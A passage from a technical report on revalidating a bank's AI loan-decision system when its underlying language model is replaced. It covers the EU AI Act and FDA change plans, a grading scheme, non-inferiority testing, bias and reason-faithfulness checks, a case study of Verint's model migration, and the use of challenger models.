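The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market and again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it, and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. When a system continues to learn in use, changes that its provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

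The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals. This probably covers the invented bank's loans to sole traders, but probably not its loans to companies. Because the bank built the system itself, it would be the provider and would carry out the conformity assessment internally.

Schnurr discusses a case very close to a swap, in which the vendor of a recruitment system replaces its general-purpose model with a newer version and accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the initial assessment anticipated, and Schnurr leaves the question open. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on it in June 2026. The exception for systems that continue to learn seems to fit poorly, since a replacement model hasn't learned anything from use in the system. The bank would have a better argument if its first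 assessment had planned for replacements and set limits on them.

As Schnurr points out, this gives providers a reason to define the first assessment broadly. A bank that wrote "we may replace the model" would have foreseen every swap without assessing any. If a swap counts as a substantial modification, the bank may still be able to reuse some earlier work. EU product guidance, which the Act's concept builds on, does not require repeat tests for aspects that a modification leaves unaffected.

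The rules for high-risk uses such as credit apply from 2 December 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*. The law firm notes that systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly. It adds that the cut-off for this exemption in the Act and the guidelines was still 2 August 2026, the date the rules were originally due to apply. A model swap might end a loan system's exemption, so the bank should take legal advice first.

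### Whether a plan can cover a new foundation model

The hypothetical bank could write its own change plan, with its validators taking the FDA's role. For a new dated version of the same model, the plan might read as follows (the numbers are made up).

- Only the model version changes. The prompt, settings and retrieval software stay as they are.
- The bank runs both versions on the same recent applications and has lenders judge the ones where the recommendations differ.
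- The swap goes ahead if no more than 1.5% of recommendations change, the approval rate moves by less than one percentage point, and the lenders find no more new errors than corrections.
- If the new version misses any of these marks, the plan no longer applies and the validators decide what else to test.
- The plan expires after a year.

Such a plan is useful mainly because the bank agrees on the pass marks before anyone knows the results or has a deadline to meet. It also saves time when a retirement notice arrives.

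A new foundation model is harder to include. The argument for including it is that the bank can judge a rented model only by its behaviour, so if a replacement passes every test, it may not matter whether the provider adjusted the old model or trained another from scratch. The FDA has not excluded this approach. Its guidance covers generative AI, though without specific advice on it, and its list of suitable changes is only illustrative.

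The case against relying on a plan written in advance is stronger. A device maker that retrains its own model knows what it is changing and can foresee many of the risks, but a bank may write its plan before the replacement model exists. The bank's tests also reflect the mistakes of earlier models, and Cacioli's results suggest that the next model will make different ones. It could therefore pass the old tests and still fail at something they don't cover.

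The bank can still agree in advance how to test a model from a new generation or another provider. The plan would specify the test files, the minimum pass marks and who judges the results. A new dated version of the current model could go straight into use if it passed, but a model from a new generation or another provider would also need a fresh risk review before approval.

### A grading table

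The grades below are a synthesis of the EU capital rules, the medical plans and the evidence on changed decisions. No regulator has issued them. The bank first judges what is at stake by considering the consequences of a wrong decision, whether it can reverse that decision, and whether a person reviews it.

- **Low stakes:** a wrong output costs little, as with a summary of an internal meeting.
- **Medium stakes:** a wrong decision could do serious harm, but a person checks each one before it takes effect, or the bank can reverse it in time. A blocked card payment that the customer can release with a phone call is an example.
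- **High stakes:** a wrong decision could do serious harm, and neither protection exists.

The loan system is high-stakes because nobody reviews its approvals and declines and the bank can't easily recover money it has lent to a failing business. Human review should lower the stakes only if the reviewers have time to disagree with the model. Even then, review is weakest just after a swap, when reviewers are still looking for the old model's mistakes.

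The bank then uses the screening run to judge the size of the change. If two runs of the old model differ on 0.9% of applications, the bank might call a difference of up to 1.5% small and up to 3% moderate. Anything above 3%, or above 10% for an important type of applicant, would be large. A switch to a new generation, another provider or a smaller model would count as large whatever the screening showed. These limits are judgements, and the bank should set them before it sees any results.

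| Stakes | Small change | Moderate change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Grade 1 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
| Medium | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
| High | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |

| Grade | Checks due |
|---|---|
| 1 | Record the new version, run a few standard cases, and read some live outputs in the first week |
| 2 | Grade 1, plus reading a sample of the changed decisions and testing every system that uses the output |
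| 3 | Grade 2, plus an independent test of accuracy for each main type of case, with repeated runs, and a review of the prompt |
| 4 | Grade 3, plus the other checks due for a new model, including its design, its response to altered inputs, its results on old cases with known outcomes, and the provider |

If the bank can't decide between two grades, it should take the higher one, as under the EU rules. A forced swap gets the same grade as a voluntary one. When there isn't enough time for the checks, the bank can reduce the risk until it finishes them, for example by capping the size of loan the model can approve alone and sending larger ones to staff.

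Grading revalidation saves effort mostly on lower-stakes systems. Suppose a bank has 300 systems on a retiring model, of which 20 have high stakes, 80 medium and 200 low. Fully revalidating all of them, at ten working days each, would take 3,000 days. The retirement is a large change for every system, so the high-stakes systems fall into grade 4, the medium into grade 3 and the low into grade 2. If these grades take ten days, four days and one day per system, respectively, the total is 200 + 320 + 200 = 720 days.

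### Four swaps at the invented bank

Suppose the provider releases a new dated version of the model the bank already uses. The screening run shows that only 1.3% of recommendations differ and that the changes aren't concentrated in any one type of applicant, so the swap is grade 2. That is 130 changed recommendations per 10,000 applications, few enough for experienced lenders to read them all instead of a sample, though many will be for borderline files whose recommendations change from one run to the next anyway. If 2.4% had changed, the swap would have been grade 3, and the validators would have tested accuracy themselves.

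A new generation from the same provider is grade 4. The bank has to recheck the prompt, the retrieval settings and the wording on referrals, because it fitted all of them to the old model. It doesn't have to retest parts that the model can't affect, such as the credit bureau feed or the fixed ceiling on loan size. Releases such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which followed GPT-6 Sol, should count as new generations here. The upgrades Xu and Wu tested were of this kind.

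Moving to another provider is also grade 4, and the bank can reuse less of its earlier work. The new model may differ in which requests it refuses, how it formats answers and how it responds to settings. The bank's knowledge of how the old provider handles faults and updates no longer helps. Even if the bank wants the new model only as a fallback, it needs to complete the grade 4 checks before the model handles its first live application, because in an outage of a few hours the fallback could assess applications from dozens of businesses.

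The bank will be most tempted to grade the swap too low when the new model is the smaller, cheaper one. That model might agree with the current one on 98% of recent applications because most applications are straightforward. It could still do worse on long or unusual files, and an ordinary month may contain too few of these to reveal the problem, so the bank should add more of them to the test. It should also set a strict limit on any loss of accuracy, as in the FDA's example of the faster imaging system, because the bank gets the savings while applicants bear some of the harm from mistakes.

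The bank could use the smaller, cheaper model with less at stake. If staff checked every approval and decline before it took effect, the system would drop to medium stakes and the swap to grade 3, but checking 9,000 extra files a month would probably cost more than the bank saved. A better option might be to let the smaller model extract figures from the accounts while the larger one makes the recommendation. The bank could then check the figures against the documents, though it would still need to test the two models together.

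### Small changes that add up

A series of grade 2 swaps could substantially change the loan system without a full validation. Suppose the provider releases four dated versions in a year, and each lowers the approval rate for businesses owned by recent immigrants by 0.7 percentage points, which is within a limit of one point. By the end of the year, the rate has fallen from 60% to 57.2%, and 56 fewer of the 2,000 such businesses that apply each month are approved.

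The EU's ban on splitting changes only partly solves this problem. It would stop the bank from introducing a new model one region at a time and grading each region separately. It would also make the bank grade together a new model and a rewritten prompt introduced at the same time. But when a provider releases four updates over a year, no one has split a change, and it is debatable whether the updates are changes of the same kind.

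Schnurr mainly recommends that routine updates stay outside the rules. Schnurr also suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments to check whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, but warns that these would create extra work. CERRE's members, which include Microsoft and Apple, supported the series that includes Schnurr's paper and would benefit from its main recommendation. Regardless of who benefits, periodic reassessment is a sensible way to balance that recommendation.

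Medical device plans offer a more precise method. The FDA expects makers to compare each modified version with the unmodified device, and IMDRF calls for continued monitoring of cumulative changes. The invented bank could likewise compare each new version with both its predecessor and the last version that went through grade 4, then use the larger difference to set the grade. In the example above, the second update would already fail the one-point limit because it differs from the fully validated version by 1.4 points.

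A direct comparison works better than adding up the individual changes, because only a direct comparison shows whether later changes reversed earlier ones, as in Xu and Wu's mathematics tests, or built up in one direction.

The last fully validated version may no longer exist, so the bank has to store that version's answers while it still can, on a fixed set of applications and with several runs of each. It should store the extracted figures and the reasons along with the recommendations, because a later version might reach the same recommendations from worse readings of the accounts. It should also keep the passages the retrieval software supplied, so it can tell a change in the model from a change in the model's input.

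The stored applications will gradually become less typical of the businesses that apply, and the bank can't add new ones because it can no longer run the old model on them. The bank should therefore set a date for the next full validation even if no comparison exceeds a limit. When a model lasts about a year, its retirement will often trigger a full validation anyway, but without a set date, a bank that moves from one dated version to the next could go much longer without one.

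## Testing the replacement against the model in use

Grade 3 and grade 4 swaps need an independent test of accuracy. The old model is the benchmark, because the bank has been willing to lend on its recommendations. The test has to compare the two models on the same applications, and the bank has to finish it before the provider shuts the old model down.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Freeze every part of the system except the model.
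2. Choose the test cases.
3. Write down the pass marks.
4. Run both models several times on each case.
5. Grade the recommendations without knowing which model made them.
6. Analyse the differences case by case.
7. Record the raw answers along with the results.

The team must set the pass marks before it runs the tests. A team that has seen the results and wants to replace the model can usually find a standard that the replacement meets.

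### Freezing the system and choosing cases

*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) shows why a comparison is hard to interpret when the settings change along with the model. Ku and Siddiqui compared a Llama model's answers with those of the replacement its host recommended. Of 50 approve-or-decline decisions, 19 reversed, and approvals fell from 46% to 12%. But the replacement's limit on answer length was more than seven times as high, and it ran with a reasoning setting that the Llama model did not use. Because they were reanalysing old answers, they could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the settings.

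The bank should give both models the same prompt, the same settings and the same passages from each applicant's accounts. It should save the passages once and reuse them, so that a change in the retrieval software isn't mistaken for a change in the model. If the replacement doesn't support one of the old settings, the bank has to change that setting and record the change. If engineers have rewritten the prompt, the bank should test both versions on both models.

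The bank should compare the models on two sets of cases. The first, a random sample of recent applications, shows how often each model is right in ordinary use. But if farms send 500 of the 10,000 monthly applications, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about 50 from farms. The second set should therefore contain extra farm applications, very long files, accounts from a recession and applications that earlier models got wrong. The bank should report the results separately, because a combined score would not measure accuracy on either ordinary or difficult applications.

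Some files have no label, such as "farm", to sort them by. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at Wells Fargo describe a common solution in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025). Software converts each text into numbers that represent its meaning and groups similar texts, and the validators sample from every group. The paper was written under the old American guidance, but the sampling method doesn't depend on that guidance.

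### What to test, and the pass marks

The pass marks below are invented. The bank should base its own on the harm that each kind of failure would do.

| What the bank tests | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | No more than one percentage point worse than the old model |
| Severe errors, such as approving an insolvent business | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 applications |
| Demographic groups | No group more than three points worse; no clear effect from changing a name alone |
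| Reasons given to declined applicants | The file supports the stated reasons in at least 98% of declines |
| Refusals to process an application | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| Output format | Software can read at least 999 answers in 1,000 |
| Response time | 95% of answers within 20 seconds, at the busiest time of day |

A refusal here means the model will not do the task, perhaps because the applicant sells firearms and the request resembles something it was trained to avoid. The bank should count refusals separately from referrals to staff, which are a legitimate recommendation.

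Refusals and unreadable answers must stay in the results. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports an experiment on start-up funding in which only 251 of 248,400 answers were in the wrong format. One model's failures were concentrated among founders with minority names and less prestigious universities, so discarding them would have biased that model's result.

An average response time can hide the slow answers that customers and staff notice. The bank should look at the slowest 5% of responses and test during working hours, when the provider is busy.

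### Running and grading

One run per case is not enough. In *PriorProof* (2026), a study of how to judge the novelty of mathematical proofs, Xu and Wu put 100 cases to GPT-5 mini twice with identical settings, and 17 of the decisions changed. Results vary less on some other tasks. When Yadav (2026), in *MemStrata*, repeated unchanged requests to a model answering questions about old conversations, 1.5% to 2.3% of the grades changed.

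The bank could run each of 1,000 applications five times through each model, for a total of 10,000 requests, as many as a month of live applications. It can compare the recommendation each model gives most often for each application. It should also compare the share of runs that are correct, because a live application gets only one run. A model that is right in three out of five runs passes a majority count but would give the wrong recommendation 40% of the time.

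The old and new models should run on the same days, with their requests mixed together. Facchini put the same start-up pitch to a fixed version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later, varying the founder's name and university. The model's overall pattern of preferences had changed, although no single preference changed clearly under the strictest test. While the old model is still available, it is therefore better to collect new answers from it than to rely on last year's validation results. The stored answers remain useful for measuring how much the system has changed over several replacements.

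Experienced lenders then grade the recommendations. To compare the models' accuracy, they only need to read the files on which the recommendations differ. Where the models agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those files don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the models disagree on 120 of the 1,000 applications. The lenders judge these files without knowing which model made which recommendation. They find that only the new model is right on 55, only the old model is right on 40, and neither is right on 25.

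### Better, or just no worse

The 55 improvements and 40 losses give the replacement a net gain of 15 cases in 1,000, or 1.5 percentage points. Another 1,000 applications would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much the figure typically varies from sample to sample:

standard error = √(improved + worsened − (improved − worsened)² ÷ cases) ÷ cases

The standard error here is √(95 − 0.225) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.97 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, from about −0.4 to +3.4 points.

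The interval includes zero, so the test does not show that the replacement is better. A non-inferiority test checks whether the replacement is worse by more than a margin set in advance. The bank's margin is one point, or 100 more wrong recommendations a month. The bottom of the interval, −0.4, is above −1, so the replacement passes. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), a statistical paper on evaluating predictions, recommends this kind of test when a candidate has some other advantage, such as lower cost. It also suits a forced swap, where the bank can't keep the old model and mainly needs to avoid a worse one. If the bank is switching to get better decisions, a pass is not enough to justify the switch.

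Comparing the models case by case makes the test much more precise, because both models face the same applications and the comparison removes the variation that comes from some being harder than others. Suppose the old model is right on 850 applications and the new one on 865. If the bank treated these as results from two unrelated samples, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, the confidence interval for the difference would run from −1.6 to +4.6, and the same replacement would fail the test.

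Even so, 1,000 cases is a small sample for a one-point margin. If the two models were equally accurate and disagreed as often as in the example, the replacement would pass only about 18% of the time. The bank would need around 7,400 cases to give it an 80% chance of passing. With a two-point margin and 1,000 cases, an equally accurate replacement would pass about half the time. The bank has to make this calculation before it starts, because too small a test may reject a good model, and it must not widen the margin afterwards.

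In Yadav's non-inferiority tests, which used a margin of three points, GLM 5.3 flash passed as a replacement for a Qwen model, with 462 correct answers out of 500 against 463. Muse Spark 1.3, tested on 269 questions, did not pass, but that result is inconclusive. The model may be more than three points worse, or there may have been too little evidence to show that it isn't. Yadav works for the company that sells the memory software in the test, though the margin was fixed in advance.

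The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If one accountant prepared 30 of the applications in the same unusual layout, a model that misreads the layout could get all 30 wrong. *Beyond Point Estimates* gives a method for such clusters. The bank could treat applications from the same source as one unit when it calculates the interval, which will usually make the interval wider.

### Severe errors and small groups

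Average accuracy counts a bad approval and a bad decline equally. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest multiplying the probability of each outcome by its cost. Suppose a bad approval costs the bank €20,000 and a bad decline €2,000. If the replacement's 55 corrections are 5 bad approvals and 50 bad declines, they save €200,000. If its 40 new errors are 15 bad approvals and 25 bad declines, they cost €350,000. The replacement is more accurate but costs the bank €150,000 more than the model in use on 1,000 applications. These figures leave out what a bad decline costs the declined business.

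The bank may want the replacement to make none of the most severe errors, but a test with no such errors can't guarantee that. If the replacement makes no severe errors in 1,000 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A model with that rate would get through 1,000 cases without a severe error about 5% of the time. At 10,000 applications a month, a 0.3% rate would mean about 30 severe errors a month. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 cases without a severe error.

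Lenders checking for severe errors must also review cases where the models agree, because both models may make the same error. At ten minutes a file, reviewing 3,000 files would take 500 hours. A targeted sample can reduce the work, but only if the bank can tell in advance which files could produce a severe error. If only a tenth of applicants are weak enough for an approval to be a severe error, 300 files from that group with no severe errors would show a rate below 1% within the group, or below 0.1% of all applications.

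Small groups of applicants have the same problem. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases come from farms, and the same proportions improve and worsen. The estimated gain is still 1.5 points, but the interval is now about 6 points either side, from −4.5 to +7.5, which is compatible with either a serious decline or a large improvement for farms. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either side would require about 900 farms. The bank can collect more cases from important groups, but it will probably have too few for every combination of industry, region and owner's background.

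### Demographic groups

Matched pairs are copies of one application that differ only in a detail such as the owner's name. They are a more sensitive test of whether a model treats groups differently, and the bank doesn't have to find hundreds of comparable applicants to use them.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) made matched versions of 8,373 real American mortgage applications. They kept each applicant's finances the same and changed only the neighbourhood, which they described to the model by its relative income and percentage of minority residents. Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of applications set in Hispanic neighbourhoods of New York state and 34.0% of the same applications set in white neighbourhoods, a gap of 20.6 percentage points before rounding. A Mistral model of similar size showed almost no gap. A lender that replaced the Mistral model with the Llama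 model would have introduced a large disparity that tests of the old model gave no reason to expect.

The gaps may be smaller in other systems, because these were small open models and a careful lender would not put the percentage of minority residents in its prompt. Agarwal and colleagues also tried instructing the models to be fair or to ignore the neighbourhood. This did not consistently reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them, so the bank should not accept such an instruction as a fix without repeating the test.

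Facchini's results show why the bank needs to repeat the whole test for each replacement. In all four pairs of models tested, the pattern of preferences for founders' gender, origin and university differed between the older model and its successor. The older DeepSeek model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. With its successor, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts shrank to about €9,000. A fund that checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. Similarly, the bank should compare approvals, declines and referrals, since a group might be declined no more often than before but wait longer because the model refers its applications to staff more often.

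Elite education is not a legally protected characteristic. Only the OpenAI pair ran on the same day, so the other comparisons may include changes over the year between runs. But a deployer replacing a model it tested a year ago faces both the change of model and any changes over that year.

On 21 July 2026, the US federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act stopped recognising disparate impact, which is liability for a practice that harms a group without any intent to discriminate. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the change is being challenged in court, with written arguments due until January 2027. An article on Mondaq advises lenders to keep analysing disparate impact, because they can still be liable for it under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Intentional discrimination is still illegal nationwide, and a bank that ignored a clear effect in its own matched pairs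 would struggle to explain why.

### Reasons given to declined applicants

A U.S. lender that rejects an application generally has to give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them, though the procedure for business applicants depends on their revenue. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) interprets the accuracy requirement to mean that the notice must be faithful to the model that made the decision.

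A bank using a scorecard can calculate which factors lowered an applicant's score the most. A language model writes its reasons as text, and a plausible reason may have had little to do with the recommendation. The bank therefore has to test the replacement's reasons as well as its decisions.

The easiest way to test a stated reason is to check it against the file. If the loan model declines a business for having no tax return, staff can look for the tax return. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) prompted small open models to choose between candidate answers to trivia questions and describe what was missing from one they rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the text.

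Rastogi also added the missing fact and asked again, to test whether the reasons affected the choice. For comparison, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile. The missing fact clearly changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence in only one of three experiments. The irrelevant sentence sometimes changed the choice too, more often when it was added to the option the model had criticised.

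The bank can adapt this method. When the model gives low cash reserves as the reason for a decline, the bank raises the reserves in a copy of the file and runs it several times. In another copy, it changes a figure of similar size that should not matter. If only the change in reserves changes the recommendation, the stated reason probably contributed to the decline. If neither change does, the reason may be false, or the business may have had several weaknesses, any of which was enough for a decline. The bank would then have to change the stated factors together.

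Replacing a model can change the reasons given for decisions even when the decisions stay the same. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, the Mistral model made almost the same decisions for both versions of an application, yet it usually gave more reasons for denial when the neighbourhood had more minority residents. A change in reasons has practical consequences for the bank's applicants. A business that the old model declined for low reserves might spend six months building them up, apply again and be declined by the new model because of its lease.

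Comparing the wording of the reasons would produce too many false alarms. Ku and Siddiqui found that two Llama models often changed the text of their reasons between identical runs while their decision stayed the same. The bank should have the old and new models choose reasons from the same fixed list, and compare how often each reason appears. It should look especially closely at any rise in a catch-all category such as "other", because applicants can't learn from it what to improve.

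### The record

The test file should contain the cases, the prompt and settings, the dated pass marks, every raw answer and grade, any departure from the plan, and the model name returned with each response. Facchini did not store the model names in 2025 and had to use the program code and billing records to work out which models had answered. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI's billing history no longer went back far enough.

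Ku and Siddiqui note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years but does not require anyone to keep the model running. If an applicant complains next year, the bank can look up what the old model recommended but not what it would have recommended with different accounts. The bank should therefore run its matched pairs and altered files through the old model before the shutdown date, even if it does not need the answers yet.

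### The migration at Verint

Casey and colleagues give the fullest account of a real test. It covers the replacement of Claude 3 Haiku in Verint's system, which answers customer-service questions from a set of documents. Eleven models passed the company's internal checks. The team dropped two models, both GPT-OSS, over their output format. Qwen3-32B had the same fault at first, but adding examples to its prompt fixed it.

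The team tested the other nine on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a public collection, and on a smaller internal set. The paper says the internal set had 51 questions, but its percentages fit 94. An AI grader, Claude 4 Sonnet, marked the answers. To check how far to trust it, three people together judged a sample of the answers without seeing its marks. The team compared five ways of grading, three from a toolkit called RAGAS and two of its own.

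| Grading method | Internal set: right answers accepted | Internal set: wrong answers accepted | HotpotQA: right answers accepted | HotpotQA: wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS correctness | 76% | 69% | 75% | 20% |
| RAGAS faithfulness | 88% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| RAGAS relevance | 81% | 81% | 67% | 40% |
| Verint, against a model answer | 86% | 50% | 85% | 30% |
| Verint, against the source documents | 90% | 38% | 88% | 10% |

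The relevance grader accepted right and wrong answers equally often on the internal set, so its marks there were no guide to correctness. Even the best method accepted more than a third of the wrong answers. These rates are uncertain because the human sample included only about 14 wrong answers from the internal set and 8 from HotpotQA. The team dropped a third test set, SQuAD, because it had too few wrong answers to measure the graders.

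Casey and colleagues used the best grader and adjusted for its mistakes. They estimated the probability that an answer was right, given the grader's mark. On the internal set, this was about 71% for an accepted answer and 13% for a rejected one. They then repeated the calculation many times with different plausible error rates, and used the spread of the results to get a 90% interval for the difference between each model and the old one.

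| Model | Internal set: change in points (90% interval) | HotpotQA: change in points (90% interval) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | +8.2 (3.9 to 12.7) | Suitable, but expensive |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +9.9 (4.6 to 15.8) | +7.2 (3.0 to 11.7) | Dropped as too slow |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | +6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) | Chosen as the main model |
| Qwen3-235B | +9.1 (4.2 to 14.7) | +5.6 (1.7 to 9.7) | Suitable, not chosen |
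| Nova Pro | +5.6 (0.7 to 11.2) | +6.8 (2.5 to 11.4) | Suitable, but expensive |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | +5.6 (0.2 to 11.6) | +5.5 (2.0 to 9.3) | Dropped for style |
| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | +4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) | Chosen for processing files |
| Nova Lite | +0.7 (−4.8 to 6.4) | +2.4 (−1.9 to 6.8) | Dropped on correctness |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 (−4.8 to 6.0) | +3.4 (−0.7 to 7.6) | Dropped on correctness |
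| Nova Micro | −9.3 (−15.9 to −3.6) | −1.3 (−5.6 to 3.0) | Dropped on correctness |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the most accurate candidates, but its median response took 1.7 to 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 for the old model. Qwen3-32B took about 0.6 seconds, was the cheapest of the finalists and was available in every region Verint needed.

The team had planned to drop any model that was measurably less correct than the old one. Only Nova Micro met that criterion, yet the team also dropped Nova Lite and Gemma because it could not confidently say that they were better. This did little harm because Verint had plenty of other candidates, but a bank that changed its rule in the same way could reject its only available replacement.

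A more serious weakness is that the adjustment for grading errors starts by assuming each answer is as likely to be wrong as right, although the human judges found about three-quarters of the internal answers correct. This makes differences between models look too small. With the grader's error rates on the internal set, a real fall of 10 points in correctness would lower the share of accepted answers by about 5.3 points, and the method would report a fall of about 3. A standard correction recovers the full 10 by dividing the 5.3 by the difference between the grader's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers (0.90 − 0.38, or about 0.53). The problem probably doesn't change Verint's ranking of the models, but a bank that used the method with a fixed margin could pass a replacement that should fail.

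Some of the gains may also come from the new models answering more often. The old model answered "I don't know" to 12% of the internal questions, Qwen3-32B to 3% and Nova 2 Lite to 2%. The grader marked all these answers as incorrect, although Verint prefers "I don't know" to a confident mistake. A count of wrong answers that excluded "I don't know" would have shown whether the new models also made more mistakes.

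After choosing the candidates, the team tried to improve the prompt and reported the results for Nova 2 Lite. Putting the key instructions in capitals gave small gains that could have been due to chance. Asking for supporting evidence made almost no difference. Amazon's automatic prompt optimiser made the model measurably worse on HotpotQA. Another optimiser, MIPROv2, produced two prompts that raised correctness on the internal set by 7 to 8 points but made the model answer "I don't know" three times as often. Neither prompt improved the model's results on HotpotQA. None of the new prompts was clearly better on both sets, so the old prompt remained a reasonable choice.

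### How the test can mislead

Test cases become outdated as applicants change, and they can leak. HotpotQA has been public since 2018, so newer models may have trained on its questions, which would exaggerate their gains over an older model. A bank's loan files are private, but its engineers may know them well after several replacements. To address both problems, the bank should draw most test cases from applications that arrived after the replacement's release and use old cases only for comparisons over time. Garcia-Lorite and Merino similarly recommend using records of live use in the next validation.

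Treating the old model's answers as correct would penalise the replacement for every mistake it fixed. The bank avoids this by asking lenders to judge the files where the models differ, but lenders make mistakes too. One of Verint's three judges misread a document about a benefits cap and approved a wrong answer. Two lenders should grade each file separately, and a third should settle disagreements. For approved loans that are old enough, the bank can also check the lenders' judgement against whether the business repaid.

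An AI grader may share the faults of the model it grades. Verint's grader, the old model and two of the candidates were all Claude models, and the adjustment assumed that the grader made mistakes equally often for all of them. Casey and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias but argue that giving the grader reference answers reduces it. A bank should choose a grader from a company that made neither the old model nor its replacement, and measure the grader's errors separately on each model's answers.

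The grader can also change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of them the same score. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed the problem. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new grader with about 200 requests on cases of known quality. If it no longer distinguishes good cases from bad ones, the deployer should not use it. If it ranks cases differently, the deployer has to grade the old answers again. If it is just uniformly stricter or more lenient, adjusting the scores is enough. The bank should keep the grader on a fixed version for the whole comparison.

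*Prompt Migration* recommends adjusting the prompt until it passes every test. This can repair the prompt, but its score on those tests will then tend to overstate its accuracy. Suppose the bank tries ten prompts, all as good as the old system, on 1,000 cases with a standard error of 0.97 points. If chance affects each prompt's score independently, the best one will appear about 1.5 points better than the old system on average, which is as large as the whole gain in the loan example. Testing ten models and choosing the highest scorer exaggerates the winner's accuracy in the same way.

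The bank should give its engineers one set of cases for adjusting the prompt and keep another for the final test. The validators should hold the final set and use it once, after the engineers have chosen the model and prompt. If the replacement fails and the engineers see which cases it got wrong, they can use those cases in the next attempt, but the validators will need a new final set.

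## Challenger models, parallel running and approval of the switch

A replacement model can pass every test on stored applications and still fail on live ones, so careful banks introduce it gradually. Some also keep an alternative model ready.

### Challengers in credit scoring

Lenders often call the scorecard in use the champion and the alternative the challenger. A lender might use the champion for a random 95% of applications and the challenger for the other 5%. After a year or two, it compares the share of borrowers in each group who missed payments. Because applications are assigned at random, a large difference between the groups probably comes from the scorecards. A more cautious lender has the challenger score every application without affecting any decision.

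SR 11-7 recommended a similar comparison, "parallel outcomes analysis", when a bank adjusted a model. The bank compared the original and adjusted models' forecasts with what later happened. Suppose the original predicted that 4% of a group of borrowers would miss payments, the adjusted model predicted 6%, and 5.8% did, so the adjusted model was closer. If it had done no better than the original, the agencies would have expected further changes, or even a redesign, before it replaced the original.

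A bank that is forced to replace a model can't require the new model to be better, because it can't keep the original. It can still compare both models' recommendations with repayments a year later if it runs them on the same live applications before the shutdown and stores the results. The comparison will come too late for this switch, but it will show how well the lenders' judgements predicted repayment, which is useful for the next switch.

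### A standing challenger from another provider

Much of the work in a swap can be done before the retirement notice arrives. If the invented bank keeps a challenger from another provider, it can negotiate the contract, check the privacy terms, write the prompt and complete the grade 4 checks in a quiet month. When the notice arrives, the bank only has to confirm that the challenger still performs well. Nagvekar advises Microsoft's customers to always have a tested fallback available.

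The challenger needs its own prompt. In *Surrogate Fidelity*'s tests, giving a model a prompt tuned for another model changed about 10% of its individual answers, though average accuracy barely moved. With two prompts, the bank has to update and test both whenever its lending policy changes. If each model lasts about a year, the bank will also face two retirements a year instead of one.

Running the challenger on a sample keeps the cost down. Running it on 500 of the 10,000 monthly applications would add about 5% to the bank's model bill if both models cost the same. If the models disagreed on 12% of those, two lenders would each read 60 files, which would take them 20 hours a month together at ten minutes a file. The bank can also reuse some of the preparation. Casey and colleagues point out that people need to grade a set of answers only once for each test set, and can then use those grades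 to check automatic graders for later models.

A challenger from a different maker may still run on the same cloud host as the current model, and one outage could then stop both. The bank should check the host and region as well as the maker. A challenger that the bank runs itself would avoid this problem, though it might be less accurate.

### How often models make the same mistake

A second model is also useful as a check on the first, but only where the two make different mistakes. In the earlier test of 1,000 applications, the old model was wrong on 150 and the new one on 135. Both were wrong on 95, only the old model on 55, and only the new one on 40. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 20. They gave the same wrong recommendation on 70 of the 95, so a lender who reviewed only the applications on which the models disagreed would never see those 70.

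Real models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a public set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. A bank that buys models from two companies could therefore be paying twice for nearly the same model.

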